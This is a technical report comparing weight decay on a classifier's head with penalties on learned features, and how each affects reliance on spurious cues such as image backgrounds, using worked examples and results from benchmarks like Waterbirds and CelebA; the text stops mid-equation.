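# Weight decay on the classification layer compared with penalties on learned features: effects on spurious-feature reliance

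## What is a spurious feature, and where can a penalty act on a classifier?

A deep image classifier has two parts. A large network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and a final linear layer turns those numbers into a score for each class. People who train these classifiers usually add a penalty to the training loss, which grows with the size of some quantity in the model. The most common penalty, weight decay, pulls weights towards zero, while some newer proposals penalise the features instead. Both are of interest partly because classifiers often depend on cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a classifier can name the bird correctly by recognising the water. This report compares how much weight decay on the final layer and penalties on the features reduce that dependence.

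In *Elastic Representation*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the classifier as f(x) = WᵀΦ(x), where x is the input, Φ(x) is its feature vector, or representation, and W is a weight matrix with one row per feature and one column per class. The final layer, which holds W, is called the head. ResNet-50, the image network used in most of the experiments, produces 2,048 features per image, so a two-class head has about 4,000 of the network's more than 20 million weights.

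In a toy example, suppose Φ(x) has only two entries. The bird entry is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background entry is +1 for water and −1 for land. A positive score means "waterbird". A head with weight 1 on the bird and weight 3 on the background correctly gives a waterbird on water a score of 1 + 3 = 4, but wrongly gives a waterbird on land a score of 1 − 3 = −2. If the two weights are swapped, the waterbird on land scores 3 − 1 = 2, and the waterbird on water still scores 4. The two heads give different scores only to unusual photographs, where the bird and background don't match.

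The bird entry is a core feature, which predicts the label in every group or domain. The background entry is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in every group or domain. Shi, Ming and colleagues (2023) call core features "invariant" and spurious features "environmental" in *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization*.

Other definitions are causal. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature spurious if it predicts the label without being causally related to it. This is the usual sense in statistics, and it covers some harmless cases. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable and could be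 useful. A chest drain on an X-ray is a less reliable cue for a collapsed lung. The drain is a treatment for the condition, so it often appears in X-rays of patients who have it, and Izmailov and colleagues note that networks trained on such images do much worse on patients without a drain. Stability is the relevant criterion for measuring a classifier's failures, because accuracy falls only where the correlation breaks.

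Classifiers use spurious features even when they could fit the training data equally well without them. In the standard bird dataset, the bird always determines the label, while the background matches the label 95% of the time. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this as one of the most typical cases, where the core feature is perfectly informative in training and the spurious one is not. A large network can fit the same training data in many ways, and a penalty changes which of these solutions training reaches. A penalty that contains no information about birds or backgrounds could therefore still affect how much the network relies on the background.

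### Groups and worst-group accuracy

To detect the problem, researchers divide the data into groups of examples that share the same label y and the same value of the spurious attribute a. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds, for example, make four groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) compute the error rate in each group and record the highest. Worst-group accuracy is one minus that rate, which is the lowest accuracy of any group.

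Average accuracy can hide complete failure on one group. In the bird dataset's training set, 4,555 of 4,795 images have a matching background, so a classifier that uses only the background would score 95% on average and 0% in its worst group. The test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so the same classifier would get only half of those images right. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set. Published averages on this dataset usually follow that convention, so they describe performance on data with the same group proportions as the training set.

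Real networks fall between the extremes. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues used ERM with default settings to train a ResNet-50 on a dataset of bird images. The network fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

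Worst-group accuracy is only a proxy for reliance on a spurious feature. The groups in a synthetic dataset can differ only in the spurious attribute, but in real data, as the 2020 paper points out, one group may also have noisier labels, which would lower its accuracy even for a classifier that ignored the spurious attribute.

### Known groups and unseen domains

Researchers test for this kind of failure in two settings, and results from one do not necessarily carry over to the other. In group robustness, every test group appears in the training data, and only the groups' proportions differ between training and test. In domain generalisation, the test data come from a domain absent from the training data.

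*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, puts both settings into one framework. The data are a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution P_d, and training and test use different mixing weights q_d. In domain generalisation, the training and test domains do not overlap. For example, a tumour detector is trained on data from some hospitals and tested on data from another. The usual target is average error. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, and the usual target is the error on the worst test domain. Some problems combine the two settings, such as the satellite-image dataset, which has the same world regions in training and test but takes its test images from later years.

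The difference matters for a penalty because the bird training set contains 240 images whose background contradicts the label, so the training loss carries some evidence against the background. An unseen domain supplies no such evidence. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) therefore say, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, that any method for generalising to a new domain must assume that something stays constant between it and the training domains. Another difference, noted in *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), is that the domain-specific features in domain generalisation need not correlate with the class at all. For example, a sketched dog and a sketched house share a style, so the style doesn't help tell them apart.

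The proofs about feature penalties mostly concern unseen domains, while most of the measurements concern known groups. In one paper, Wen and colleagues set up the problem with different training and test domains, then report worst-group accuracy on datasets whose test groups all occur in training.

### The benchmarks

Four datasets supply most of the evidence on worst-group accuracy. The counts are for the training sets that Izmailov and colleagues describe.

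| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| CivilComments, coarse version | toxic or not | mention of a listed identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without a mention (4.7%) |
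| MultiNLI | contradiction, entailment or neutral | negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) |

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds artificially by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, with 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background. The other three datasets have weaker correlations that nobody introduced deliberately. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men, so gender is useful mainly as evidence against blond hair. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences relate. When the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", 76% of the pairs are contradictions, compared with 30% otherwise. The cue in CivilComments is weak, since 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest.

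CivilComments also comes in two versions. The coarse one has four groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of eight identities, such as female, Black or Muslim. The other has sixteen groups, one for each pair of identity and label. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that these sixteen groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Scores from the two versions do not belong in one ranking, because one is a minimum over four groups and the other is a minimum over sixteen.

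The smallest groups are also small at test time. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 180 blond men in the CelebA test set and 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set. Misclassifying one more blond man lowers that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. The standard error from sampling alone is 3.7 points for blond men at about 50% accuracy and 1.6 points for waterbirds on land at 80% accuracy. Two methods evaluated on the same test set share some of this sampling error, so the error on their difference may be smaller, but a gap of one point is weak evidence on either dataset.

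Tuning has the same difficulty, since the validation sets hold only 182 blond men and 133 waterbirds on land. Researchers often choose settings or a stopping point by worst-group accuracy on these sets, which uses group labels even when the training method does not. The Waterbirds validation set is more balanced than its training set, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that a skewed validation set would make such tuning harder and noisier.

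For unseen domains the main test is DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled. The protocol hides one domain, trains on the others, measures accuracy on the hidden one, and repeats this for each domain in turn. Shi and colleagues used five of the seven datasets:

- PACS (9,991 images), Office-Home (15,500) and DomainNet (586,575) vary the style, for example from photographs to clip art or sketches.
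- Terra Incognita (24,788) contains pictures from wildlife cameras and varies the camera's location.
- VLCS (10,729) varies the dataset that the pictures came from.

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) classifies the shifts in this way. The remaining two datasets contain handwritten digits, rotated in one and coloured in the other. *Spawrious* (2023) states that, of these datasets, only the coloured digits have a deliberate spurious correlation. It adds that Waterbirds and CelebA have such a correlation but no unseen domain. A gain on the five photographic and drawn datasets is therefore indirect evidence about spurious features, because it could come from better handling of new styles.

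### Where a penalty can sit

A penalty needs a measure of size. The ℓ1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the list (3, 4), these are 7 and 5. An "ℓ2 penalty" normally uses the squared norm. For a matrix, the Frobenius norm is the ℓ2 norm of all its entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values. A 2×2 matrix turns a unit circle into an ellipse, and its singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values.

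Let matrix A have rows (3, 3) and (4, 4), and matrix B have rows (3, 4) and (4, −3). Each row stands for an image and each column for a feature.

| Matrix | ℓ1 norm of the entries | Frobenius norm | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 7.07 | 7.07 and 0 | 7.07 |
| B | 14 | 7.07 | 5 and 5 | 10 |

Matrix A has rank one because its second feature column is a copy of the first, while B has rank two because its columns are at right angles. The entries have the same total size in both matrices, but the nuclear norm is larger for B. Shi and colleagues therefore use the nuclear norm as a convex stand-in for the rank, which is much harder to minimise directly.

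A penalty can sit in four places:

- **The head's weights**, as λ‖W‖²_F, where λ sets the strength. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study the two-class form of this penalty on top of fixed features.
- **All the weights**, as λ‖θ‖², where θ stands for every weight in the network. ResNet-50's usual setting is λ = 0.0001, and the 2019 group-shift experiments raised it as far as 1.
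- **The features**, as λ‖Φ(X)‖ in some norm. X is a batch of inputs, so Φ(X) is a matrix with one row per input. Shi and colleagues take the nuclear norm, and Wen and colleagues add a squared Frobenius norm to it in their method, ElRep.
- **The class scores**, as (λ/2)‖ŷ‖², where ŷ is the head's output. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) puts this term in place of weight decay.

Penalties on weights depend only on the model's parameters. Penalties on features and scores depend on the data in the batch as well.

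"Weight decay" and "ℓ2 penalty" are often used as synonyms, but whether they are equivalent depends on the optimiser. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that, under plain stochastic gradient descent with learning rate α, multiplying every weight by 1 − λ at each step is equivalent to adding (λ/(2α))‖θ‖² to the loss. The two differ under Adam and similar optimisers, which rescale each weight's gradient using that weight's past gradients. This rescaling also applies to the gradient of an ℓ2 penalty, so weights with large past gradients shrink less under the penalty than under weight decay.

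In the toy classifier, the background's contribution to the score is a weight times a feature value, so training could reduce it by lowering the weight or by shrinking the feature. The choice matters because, as Izmailov and colleagues found, ERM often leaves usable core features in Φ(x) while the head gives the spurious ones too much weight. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty on the head does not single out the spurious weights, because it shrinks the weight on the bird along with the weight on the background. A penalty on the norm of the features does not distinguish the two kinds of feature either. Either penalty can reduce reliance on the background only if spurious and core features differ in something the norm measures, such as their scale or the number of independent directions they occupy.

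## What does an ℓ2 penalty on the head do when the features are fixed?

When the features are fixed, an ℓ2 penalty on the head favours features with larger values, whether they are core or spurious. Suppose one feature takes the values ±5 and another takes the values ±1. To move the score by 1, the head needs a weight of 0.2 on the large feature but 1 on the small one. The penalty squares the weights, so at strength τ it adds 0.04τ to the loss for the large feature and τ for the small one.

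The effect of an ℓ2 penalty on the head is easiest to isolate in a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen network, because the penalty can change the head but not the features.

### Why directions of large variance are cheap

Real features are correlated with one another, so comparing their scales one at a time is not enough. Holstege and colleagues deal with this by changing coordinates. They start from two-class logistic regression, which minimises

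(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ wᵀφᵢ)) + τ‖w‖².

Here φᵢ is the feature vector of example i, measured from the average feature vector, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and w holds the head's weights. The product yᵢ wᵀφᵢ is the example's margin. It is positive when the head classifies the example correctly, and the loss falls as it grows. The derivation has four steps:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the features. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular directions along which the features vary without being correlated, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along direction uₖ.
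2. Whiten the features: project each example onto every direction and divide by the standard deviation there, so that zᵢₖ = uₖᵀφᵢ/√λₖ. Each new coordinate has variance 1, and no two are correlated.
3. Rewrite the head to match, with vₖ = √λₖ uₖᵀw. The scores stay the same, because wᵀφᵢ = Σₖ vₖzᵢₖ. The size of vₖ now tells how much direction k typically moves the score.
4. Rewrite the penalty. Since uₖᵀw = vₖ/√λₖ, the term τ‖w‖² becomes τ Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ.

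Each direction's contribution to the penalty is divided by its variance, λₖ. If two directions move the score equally but one has 25 times the variance of the other, it adds only a 25th as much to the penalty.

Making τ very small does not remove this preference if the data are separable, meaning that some head classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up such a head always lowers the logistic loss, so as τ approaches zero the weights grow without limit, while their direction tends to that of the max-margin classifier. This classifier minimises ‖w‖² while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. In whitened coordinates, it minimises Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ, the same weighted sum as before. Gradient descent with no penalty tends to the same direction. Large networks usually produce separable training features, so training the head without a penalty usually leaves the preference in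 place.

### A worked example with two cues

The effect can be calculated exactly for ridge regression, which replaces the logistic loss with the squared error (y − score)². Suppose a core cue of ±1 agrees with the label 95% of the time, a spurious cue of ±γ agrees 90% of the time, and the two cues are independent given the label.

The core cue's average product with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the spurious cue's is 0.8γ. The average product of the two cues is 0.9 × 0.8γ = 0.72γ. Let a be the core cue's contribution to the score, and let b be the spurious cue's contribution, which is its weight times γ. Setting the derivatives of the penalised error to zero gives two equations:

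(1 + τ)a + 0.72b = 0.9

0.72a + (1 + τ/γ²)b = 0.8

The scale γ appears only in the term τ/γ², so it has no effect without a penalty. With a penalty, using the spurious cue adds almost nothing to the penalty when γ is large. When the cues conflict, the one with the larger contribution determines the predicted class.

| Setting | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Accuracy where the spurious cue contradicts the label |
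|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0, any γ | 0.67 | 0.32 | 95% |
| τ = 1, γ = 5 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0% |
| τ = 1, γ = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 95% |
| τ = 1, γ = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 95% |
| τ = 1, whitened cues | 0.34 | 0.16 | 95% |

With γ = 5, the classifier follows the spurious cue once τ exceeds about 0.23. Accuracy on data like the training data then drops only from 95% to 90%, which is easy to overlook, but accuracy on examples whose spurious cue contradicts the label drops from 95% to zero.

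With γ = 0.2, the same penalty nearly removes the spurious cue. Accuracy doesn't improve here because the unpenalised head already followed the core cue. It would improve if the reliabilities were the other way round, with the core cue right 90% of the time and the small spurious cue right 95% of the time. The unpenalised head would then follow the spurious cue, and a penalty of τ = 1 would raise accuracy on the contradictory examples from 0% to 90%. The same penalty can thus cause the failure or cure it, depending on which cue is larger. (A penalty on the size of the features would instead weigh most heavily on the large cue.)

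With whitened features (last row), the penalty shrinks both contributions by the same factor, 1 + τ, so their ratio stays at the unpenalised value of about 2.1 for any γ. Equal scale alone does not preserve the ratio, which falls to 1.3 in the row with γ = 1. The cues there are still correlated, and a stronger penalty moves the head towards weighting each cue by its own correlation with the label.

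Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a related result for ridge regression with many features. They measure reliance on a background by replacing only the object with an unrelated one and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the background. Without a penalty, the covariance is zero on average when there are more examples than features. As the penalty grows, the covariance first rises and then falls back towards zero.

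In Bombari and Mondelli's data, the label depends only on the core features plus independent noise, so the background adds no information once the core features are known. The starting point therefore differs from the worked example, where the spurious cue contributes 0.32 even at τ = 0 because the core cue is sometimes wrong and the spurious cue supplies extra evidence.

A classifier can still rely on the spurious cue under a strong penalty, even though the covariance eventually falls. With γ = 5, the spurious contribution in the worked example peaks at about 0.65 near τ = 2.5 and falls to 0.16 by τ = 100. By then the core contribution has fallen to 0.008, so the classifier still follows the spurious cue whenever the two conflict. The covariance falls because all the scores shrink, but the classifier uses only their sign.

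Bombari and Mondelli also show that ordinary tuning does not find the penalty that minimises reliance on the background. When examples far outnumber features and the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance, the penalty that minimises the usual test loss lies in the range where the covariance is still rising. The background helps prediction on test data that resemble the training data, so tuning the penalty on such data leaves some reliance on it.

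Their result for zero penalty does not carry over to very wide models. They analyse a model that passes inputs through a large fixed layer of random weights and trains only the linear layer on top. With no explicit penalty, this model behaves like ridge regression on the original inputs with a positive penalty, whose size depends on the fixed layer's nonlinearity. In their experiments with a two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, the covariance also stayed well above zero when the penalty was close to zero.

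### How a small-norm head memorises the exceptions

When the penalty is very weak and the data are separable, a large scale alone does not make the classifier rely on the spurious cue. The max-margin classifier must classify every training example correctly, including those that the spurious cue gets wrong. Suppose the core cue always matches the label and there are no other features. Relying on the spurious cue would then lower the margins of the examples it gets wrong, and the core cue would need a larger weight to compensate. The smallest-norm solution therefore uses only the core cue, however large γ is.

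Real feature vectors also contain many details specific to single examples, and these change the result. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier with and without such example-specific noise. The spurious cue had γ = 5 and matched the label 90% of the time. Without noise, the classifier first learned the spurious cue, then shifted to the core cue to fit the examples where the spurious cue was wrong, and generalised perfectly. With noise, it fitted those examples from their noise features and never made the shift. The paper also proves this contrast in the limit of a vanishing penalty and unlimited data. Test accuracy tends to 100% without noise, but with enough noise features and a large enough spurious scale, the prediction on a new example tends to the value of the spurious attribute.

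The ℓ2 penalties explain why. Suppose the data has a core cue that always matches the label, a spurious cue of ±10 that matches it in all but ten examples, and 800 noise features with variance 1. We treat the noise vectors of those ten exceptions as exactly perpendicular to those of all other examples.

- A head that uses only the core cue needs a weight of 1, so its squared norm is 1.
- A head that uses only the spurious cue needs a weight of 0.1, which costs 0.01 and gives the majority a margin of 1. Each exception then has a margin of −1 and needs 2 more from its noise features. That costs 4/800 = 0.005 per exception, or 0.05 for all ten.

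The second head has a squared norm of 0.06 and still fits every training example. New exceptions have different noise, so the memorised weights don't correct the spurious cue's wrong prediction. Memorising more exceptions requires a larger squared norm, so the penalty favours the spurious cue most when exceptions are rare.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem based on this construction. If the exceptions are few, the noise features many and the spurious scale large enough, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious cue a larger contribution than a perfect core cue. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. In their experiment with 1,000 training examples, 300 features and a spurious cue of ±10, the cue matched the label 90% of the time in training and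 10% in testing. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training and less than 40% in testing, although the core cue alone would have given 100% in both.

Puli and colleagues then added weight decay to a version with 800 features. A coefficient of 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%. Smaller values made little difference, and larger ones lowered accuracy below the result without decay. The tiny penalty reduced some of the memorising, as the lower test loss on the exceptions shows, but a stronger one pushed the model further towards the cue that needs the least weight. This outcome fits the derivation above, although they used weight decay with a variant of Adam, which is not exactly equivalent to the penalty derived there.

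Other explanations for the same preference do not require a large spurious scale. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assume that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. A head that uses the core feature must then memorise a constant fraction of all n training examples, so its squared norm grows at least in proportion to n. A head that uses the spurious feature memorises only the minority, so a squared norm proportional to the minority's size is enough. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) compares the norms needed to fit different parts of the data with the core features alone. Fitting only the small minority group takes a smaller norm than fitting the majority or the whole dataset, so a head can keep its norm smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority. The paper calls this gap a geometric skew.

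Sagawa and colleagues' theorem guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds only if the minority makes up no more than one example in 2,001. The minority in Waterbirds is much larger, with mismatched backgrounds in about one image in 20. Sagawa and colleagues also simulated a minority of 10%, with training that gave each group equal total weight. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 55%. When they replaced the spurious features with uninformative noise, larger models no longer did worse.

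Bayat and colleagues looked for memorisation in a network trained on Waterbirds. They estimated each training image's self-influence, the change in the network's confidence in that image's label when the image is left out of training. Images with mismatched backgrounds had higher self-influence than the others, as the theory predicts. The evidence is indirect, because unusual images could have high self-influence for other reasons and the researchers trained the whole network rather than just a head.

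### A stronger penalty on frozen features

Sagawa and colleagues tested the head penalty on Waterbirds. They expanded features from a frozen ResNet-18 into 10,000 random features and fitted logistic regression with penalties from 10⁻⁹ to 100. With ERM, worst-group error was about 44% across model sizes without a penalty, and it remained high at every penalty strength they tested.

By contrast, when they reweighted the loss so that every group counted equally, the lowest worst-group error came from a penalty strong enough to stop the model fitting the training set perfectly, though average error rose. The two-cue example suggests why. After reweighting, the spurious cue agrees with the label only half the time, so its contribution is zero at every τ and there is no spurious correlation for the penalty to favour. However, reweighting has no effect on separable data with a vanishing penalty,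 because the max-margin classifier does not depend on the example weights. A stronger penalty keeps the training loss above zero, so the group weights affect the solution. The benefit came from combining the penalty with reweighting, which requires group labels.

### Experiments with whitened features

If the ℓ2 penalty's bias toward high-variance feature directions is harmful, removing that bias should help. Whitening the features removes it while keeping an ℓ2 penalty on the head. For a linear head on centred features, this combination is equivalent to spectral decoupling, a penalty on the class scores.

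Bombari and Mondelli whitened only the background in photographs of boats and trucks, to different degrees, and fitted ridge regression with a fixed penalty. The model relied less on the background as the background's variance became less concentrated in one direction. This is a controlled test of the mechanism but not a practical remedy, since it requires knowing which part of the image is spurious.

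Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared unpenalised logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis on simulated data with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,024 noise features. Unpenalised logistic regression tends to the max-margin classifier. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference between the class averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix, and so corrects for variance much as whitening does. Logistic regression kept substantial weight on the spurious feature until it had thousands of training examples, while discriminant analysis put almost none on it with as few as 16.

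Discriminant analysis's advantage over logistic regression depended on a reliable core feature. When Li and colleagues raised that feature's standard deviation within each class from 0.15 to 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse on both ordinary and shifted data.

Holstege and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 1,000 examples and a spurious feature that had scale γ = 5 and matched the label 90% of the time. After whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples. With more noise features than examples, it was lower but still far above the accuracy without whitening. They also derive the limiting weights for this case. With a noise level of 0.1 in the core and spurious features, these weights correspond to contributions of about 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the spurious one, regardless of γ.

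Whitening divides by the estimated variance, which is unreliable in directions where the features hardly vary. When the number of noise features is close to the number of examples, plain whitening inflates some of these directions so much that the head can use them to memorise examples, and accuracy in the simulation was poor. Holstege and colleagues therefore use shrinkage, which adjusts the estimated eigenvalues before the division.

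Their main experiments use features from real networks. They trained one ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, another on CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They then discarded each head and fitted a new one by ℓ2-penalised logistic regression on three versions of the features: raw, standardised and whitened. Standardisation gives every feature the same variance but doesn't remove the correlations between features. For each version they chose τ from 24 values between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁶ by validation accuracy averaged over the classes, so neither fitting nor tuning used group labels. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds for the image networks and five for BERT.

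On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over the unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over the standardised ones. Standardising alone lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so treating it as a mild form of whitening can be misleading. Whitening also gave a significant gain on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not statistically significant. The pattern was similar with newer networks and three seeds, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

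The researchers checked the mechanism by measuring the variance of the features along each head's weight vector. Heads fitted to unprocessed features pointed towards the directions of largest variance, while heads fitted after whitening pointed towards directions of much smaller variance. This supports the derivation, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty's strength, because it compared ways of preparing the features and tuned τ separately for each.

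Whitening can also be understood through margins, because the max-margin classifier on whitened features minimises the sum of the squared margins while keeping each one at 1 or more. A head that relies on the background tends to give typical images large margins and exceptions small ones, so this objective penalises it. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their simulated data with fewer features than examples, only a head that uses the core cue alone can give every example the same margin.

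Whitening added less to methods that already correct the head. Holstege and colleagues combined it with three of them:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits the head on held-out data with equal numbers from each group.
- Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives more weight to held-out examples on which the original network had low confidence in the right answer.
- NeuronTune removes features that tend to be large when the network makes mistakes.

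On Waterbirds, whitening improved DFR and AFR, and it improved NeuronTune relative to standardised features. Elsewhere the differences were not significant, apart from a loss of 0.8 points for NeuronTune on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds gain for DFR comes from an unusually hard setting, in which the validation set had only 13 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the standard one. Each balanced sample therefore contained at most 52 images for a head with 2,048 features.

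Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that whitening's main limitation is that it helps only if the high-variance directions are the spurious ones. They suggest that MultiNLI may be an exception because negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After whitening, the MultiNLI head moved to lower-variance directions, but its worst-group accuracy hardly changed.

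Whitening can do harm when the core cue is larger than the spurious one. In the reversed two-cue example, the core cue is ±1 and right 90% of the time, while the spurious cue is ±0.2 and right 95% of the time. With the ordinary penalty at τ = 1, the head follows the core cue. Whitening restores the unpenalised ratio between the cues, and accuracy on the contradictory examples falls from 90% back to 0%.

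## What changes when the penalty moves to the features, or when both parts are trained?

A penalty on feature size removes the head penalty's bias toward large-scale cues, but it does so reliably only while the head stays fixed. When both parts are trained, the network can shrink either penalty almost to zero without changing its predictions.

A simplified model in which each cue has its own feature makes the comparison exact. Cue j has standard deviation σⱼ. The network multiplies the cue by a strength bⱼ, and the head multiplies the result by a weight aⱼ. When all three are positive, the cue's contribution, cⱼ = aⱼbⱼσⱼ, is how much it typically moves the score. Real networks mix cues and apply nonlinear functions, so the model can explain tendencies in them but not predict their accuracy.

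### When one part is fixed

If the features are fixed, with strength 1, an ℓ2 penalty on the head adds the penalty's strength times c²/σ² to the loss for a contribution of size c, as derived earlier.

If the head's weight is fixed at 1 and the strength is trained instead, the feature's squared norm, averaged over the examples, is b²σ², which equals c². The penalty is the variance that the feature contributes to the score, so the cue's original scale no longer matters.

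The result depends on penalising the feature's values. An ℓ2 penalty on the coefficient b ignores σ, so the penalty for a contribution of size c would again be c²/σ². This distinction affects a synthetic test by Wen and colleagues, who fixed the head at all ones and trained only one coefficient per feature. They replaced the nuclear and Frobenius norms of the features with the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of those coefficients. In general, the replacement is exact only if the features have equal size and, for the nuclear norm, are also uncorrelated. Otherwise the test is about coefficient penalties. Because the head is fixed, the test also can't show any trade between it and the features.

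In the earlier two-cue example with γ = 5 and τ = 1, the variance penalty changes the equations for the two contributions to

2 × core + 0.72 × spurious = 0.9

0.72 × core + 2 × spurious = 0.8

The core contribution is now about 0.35, up from 0.23 under the head penalty, and the spurious contribution is about 0.27, down from 0.61. Accuracy on examples whose spurious cue contradicts the label stays at 95% instead of falling to zero. The result is the same at any scale because γ does not appear in the equations.

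The variance penalty resembles the penalty that Holstege and colleagues obtain by whitening, but the two are the same only when the features are uncorrelated. The whitening penalty applies to the variance of the whole score, and in this example it gave contributions of 0.34 and 0.16. The squared feature norm adds up the variances of the separate features and ignores their correlation, so penalizing it does not preserve the ratio between the contributions.

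Removing the scale preference can also do harm. In the reversed example, where the small spurious cue is more reliable than the core cue, the head penalty raised accuracy on the contradictory examples to 90%. Under the variance penalty, the core cue contributes 0.27 and the spurious cue 0.35, so accuracy on those examples is zero. This kind of feature penalty favours the more predictive cue, whether or not it is the core one.

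### When both parts train

Dividing the head's weights by some number and multiplying the features by the same number leaves every score unchanged. Suppose a cue must contribute ab = 2 to the score, where a is its head weight and b is the size of its feature. If a = b = √2, then a² + b² = 4, with 2 from each part. If a = 0.02 and b = 100, the score is the same, but a penalty on the head alone falls from 2 to 0.0004. Swapping the two values reduces a penalty on the feature alone by the same amount.

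A more extreme rescaling of the two parts always lowers the penalty further, so any predictor can have a penalty arbitrarily close to zero. In the ideal limit, a penalty on only one part therefore doesn't favour any predictor over another. The same problem arises in theoretical work on the last layer. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, explain that earlier papers limited the features' norms mainly to stop the features from growing without bound.

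Penalising both parts prevents this. Since (a − b)² is never negative, a² + b² is at least 2ab, with equality when a = b. The smallest penalty for a product p is therefore 2p. This minimum is proportional to the product rather than its square, so two ℓ2 penalties on the factors act as an ℓ1 penalty on their product. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (Karpel, Evron and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a two-layer network in which each input has its own chain of weights.

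The second penalty can again apply to either the feature's values or its coefficient. The table lists the penalty on a contribution of size c when the penalty strength is 1.

| What the penalty covers | What trains | Cost | Core cue, σ = 1, c = 1 | Spurious cue, σ = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head weights | head | c²/σ² | 1 | 0.04 |
| Feature values | features | c² | 1 | 1 |
| Head weights or feature values, but not both | both | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
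| Head weights and feature values | both | 2c | 2 | 2 |
| Head weights and feature coefficients | both | 2c/σ | 2 | 0.4 |

The last row describes weight decay on two layers. It still favours the large cue, by a factor of 5 instead of 25.

An ℓ1 penalty can also remove a cue completely. In the two-cue example with γ = 5, penalising the head weights and feature values at τ = 0.2 gives contributions of 0.56 from the core cue and 0.20 from the spurious cue. Above τ = 0.54, the spurious contribution is exactly zero. If the penalty covers coefficients instead of feature values, the contributions at τ = 0.2 are 0.32 and 0.53, so the classifier follows the spurious cue. Above τ = 0.38, the core contribution is zero.

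Adding layers further weakens the preference for large cues. Karpel and colleagues show that with h layers, an ℓ2 penalty on all the weights acts on their product raised to the power 2/h. The penalty for using a cue with γ = 5 is then 1/25 of the penalty for using the core cue with one layer, 1/5 with two, and about 0.45 with four. As layers are added, the penalty also gets closer to a count of the cues the network uses. These figures assume each cue keeps its own chain of weights through the network, which real layers don't guarantee.

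### When features can mix cues

The matrix version of the argument drops the assumption of one feature per cue. Let Z = Φ(X)W be the matrix of class scores for a batch. Its nuclear norm satisfies

‖Z‖∗ = min ½(‖Φ(X)‖²_F + ‖W‖²_F),

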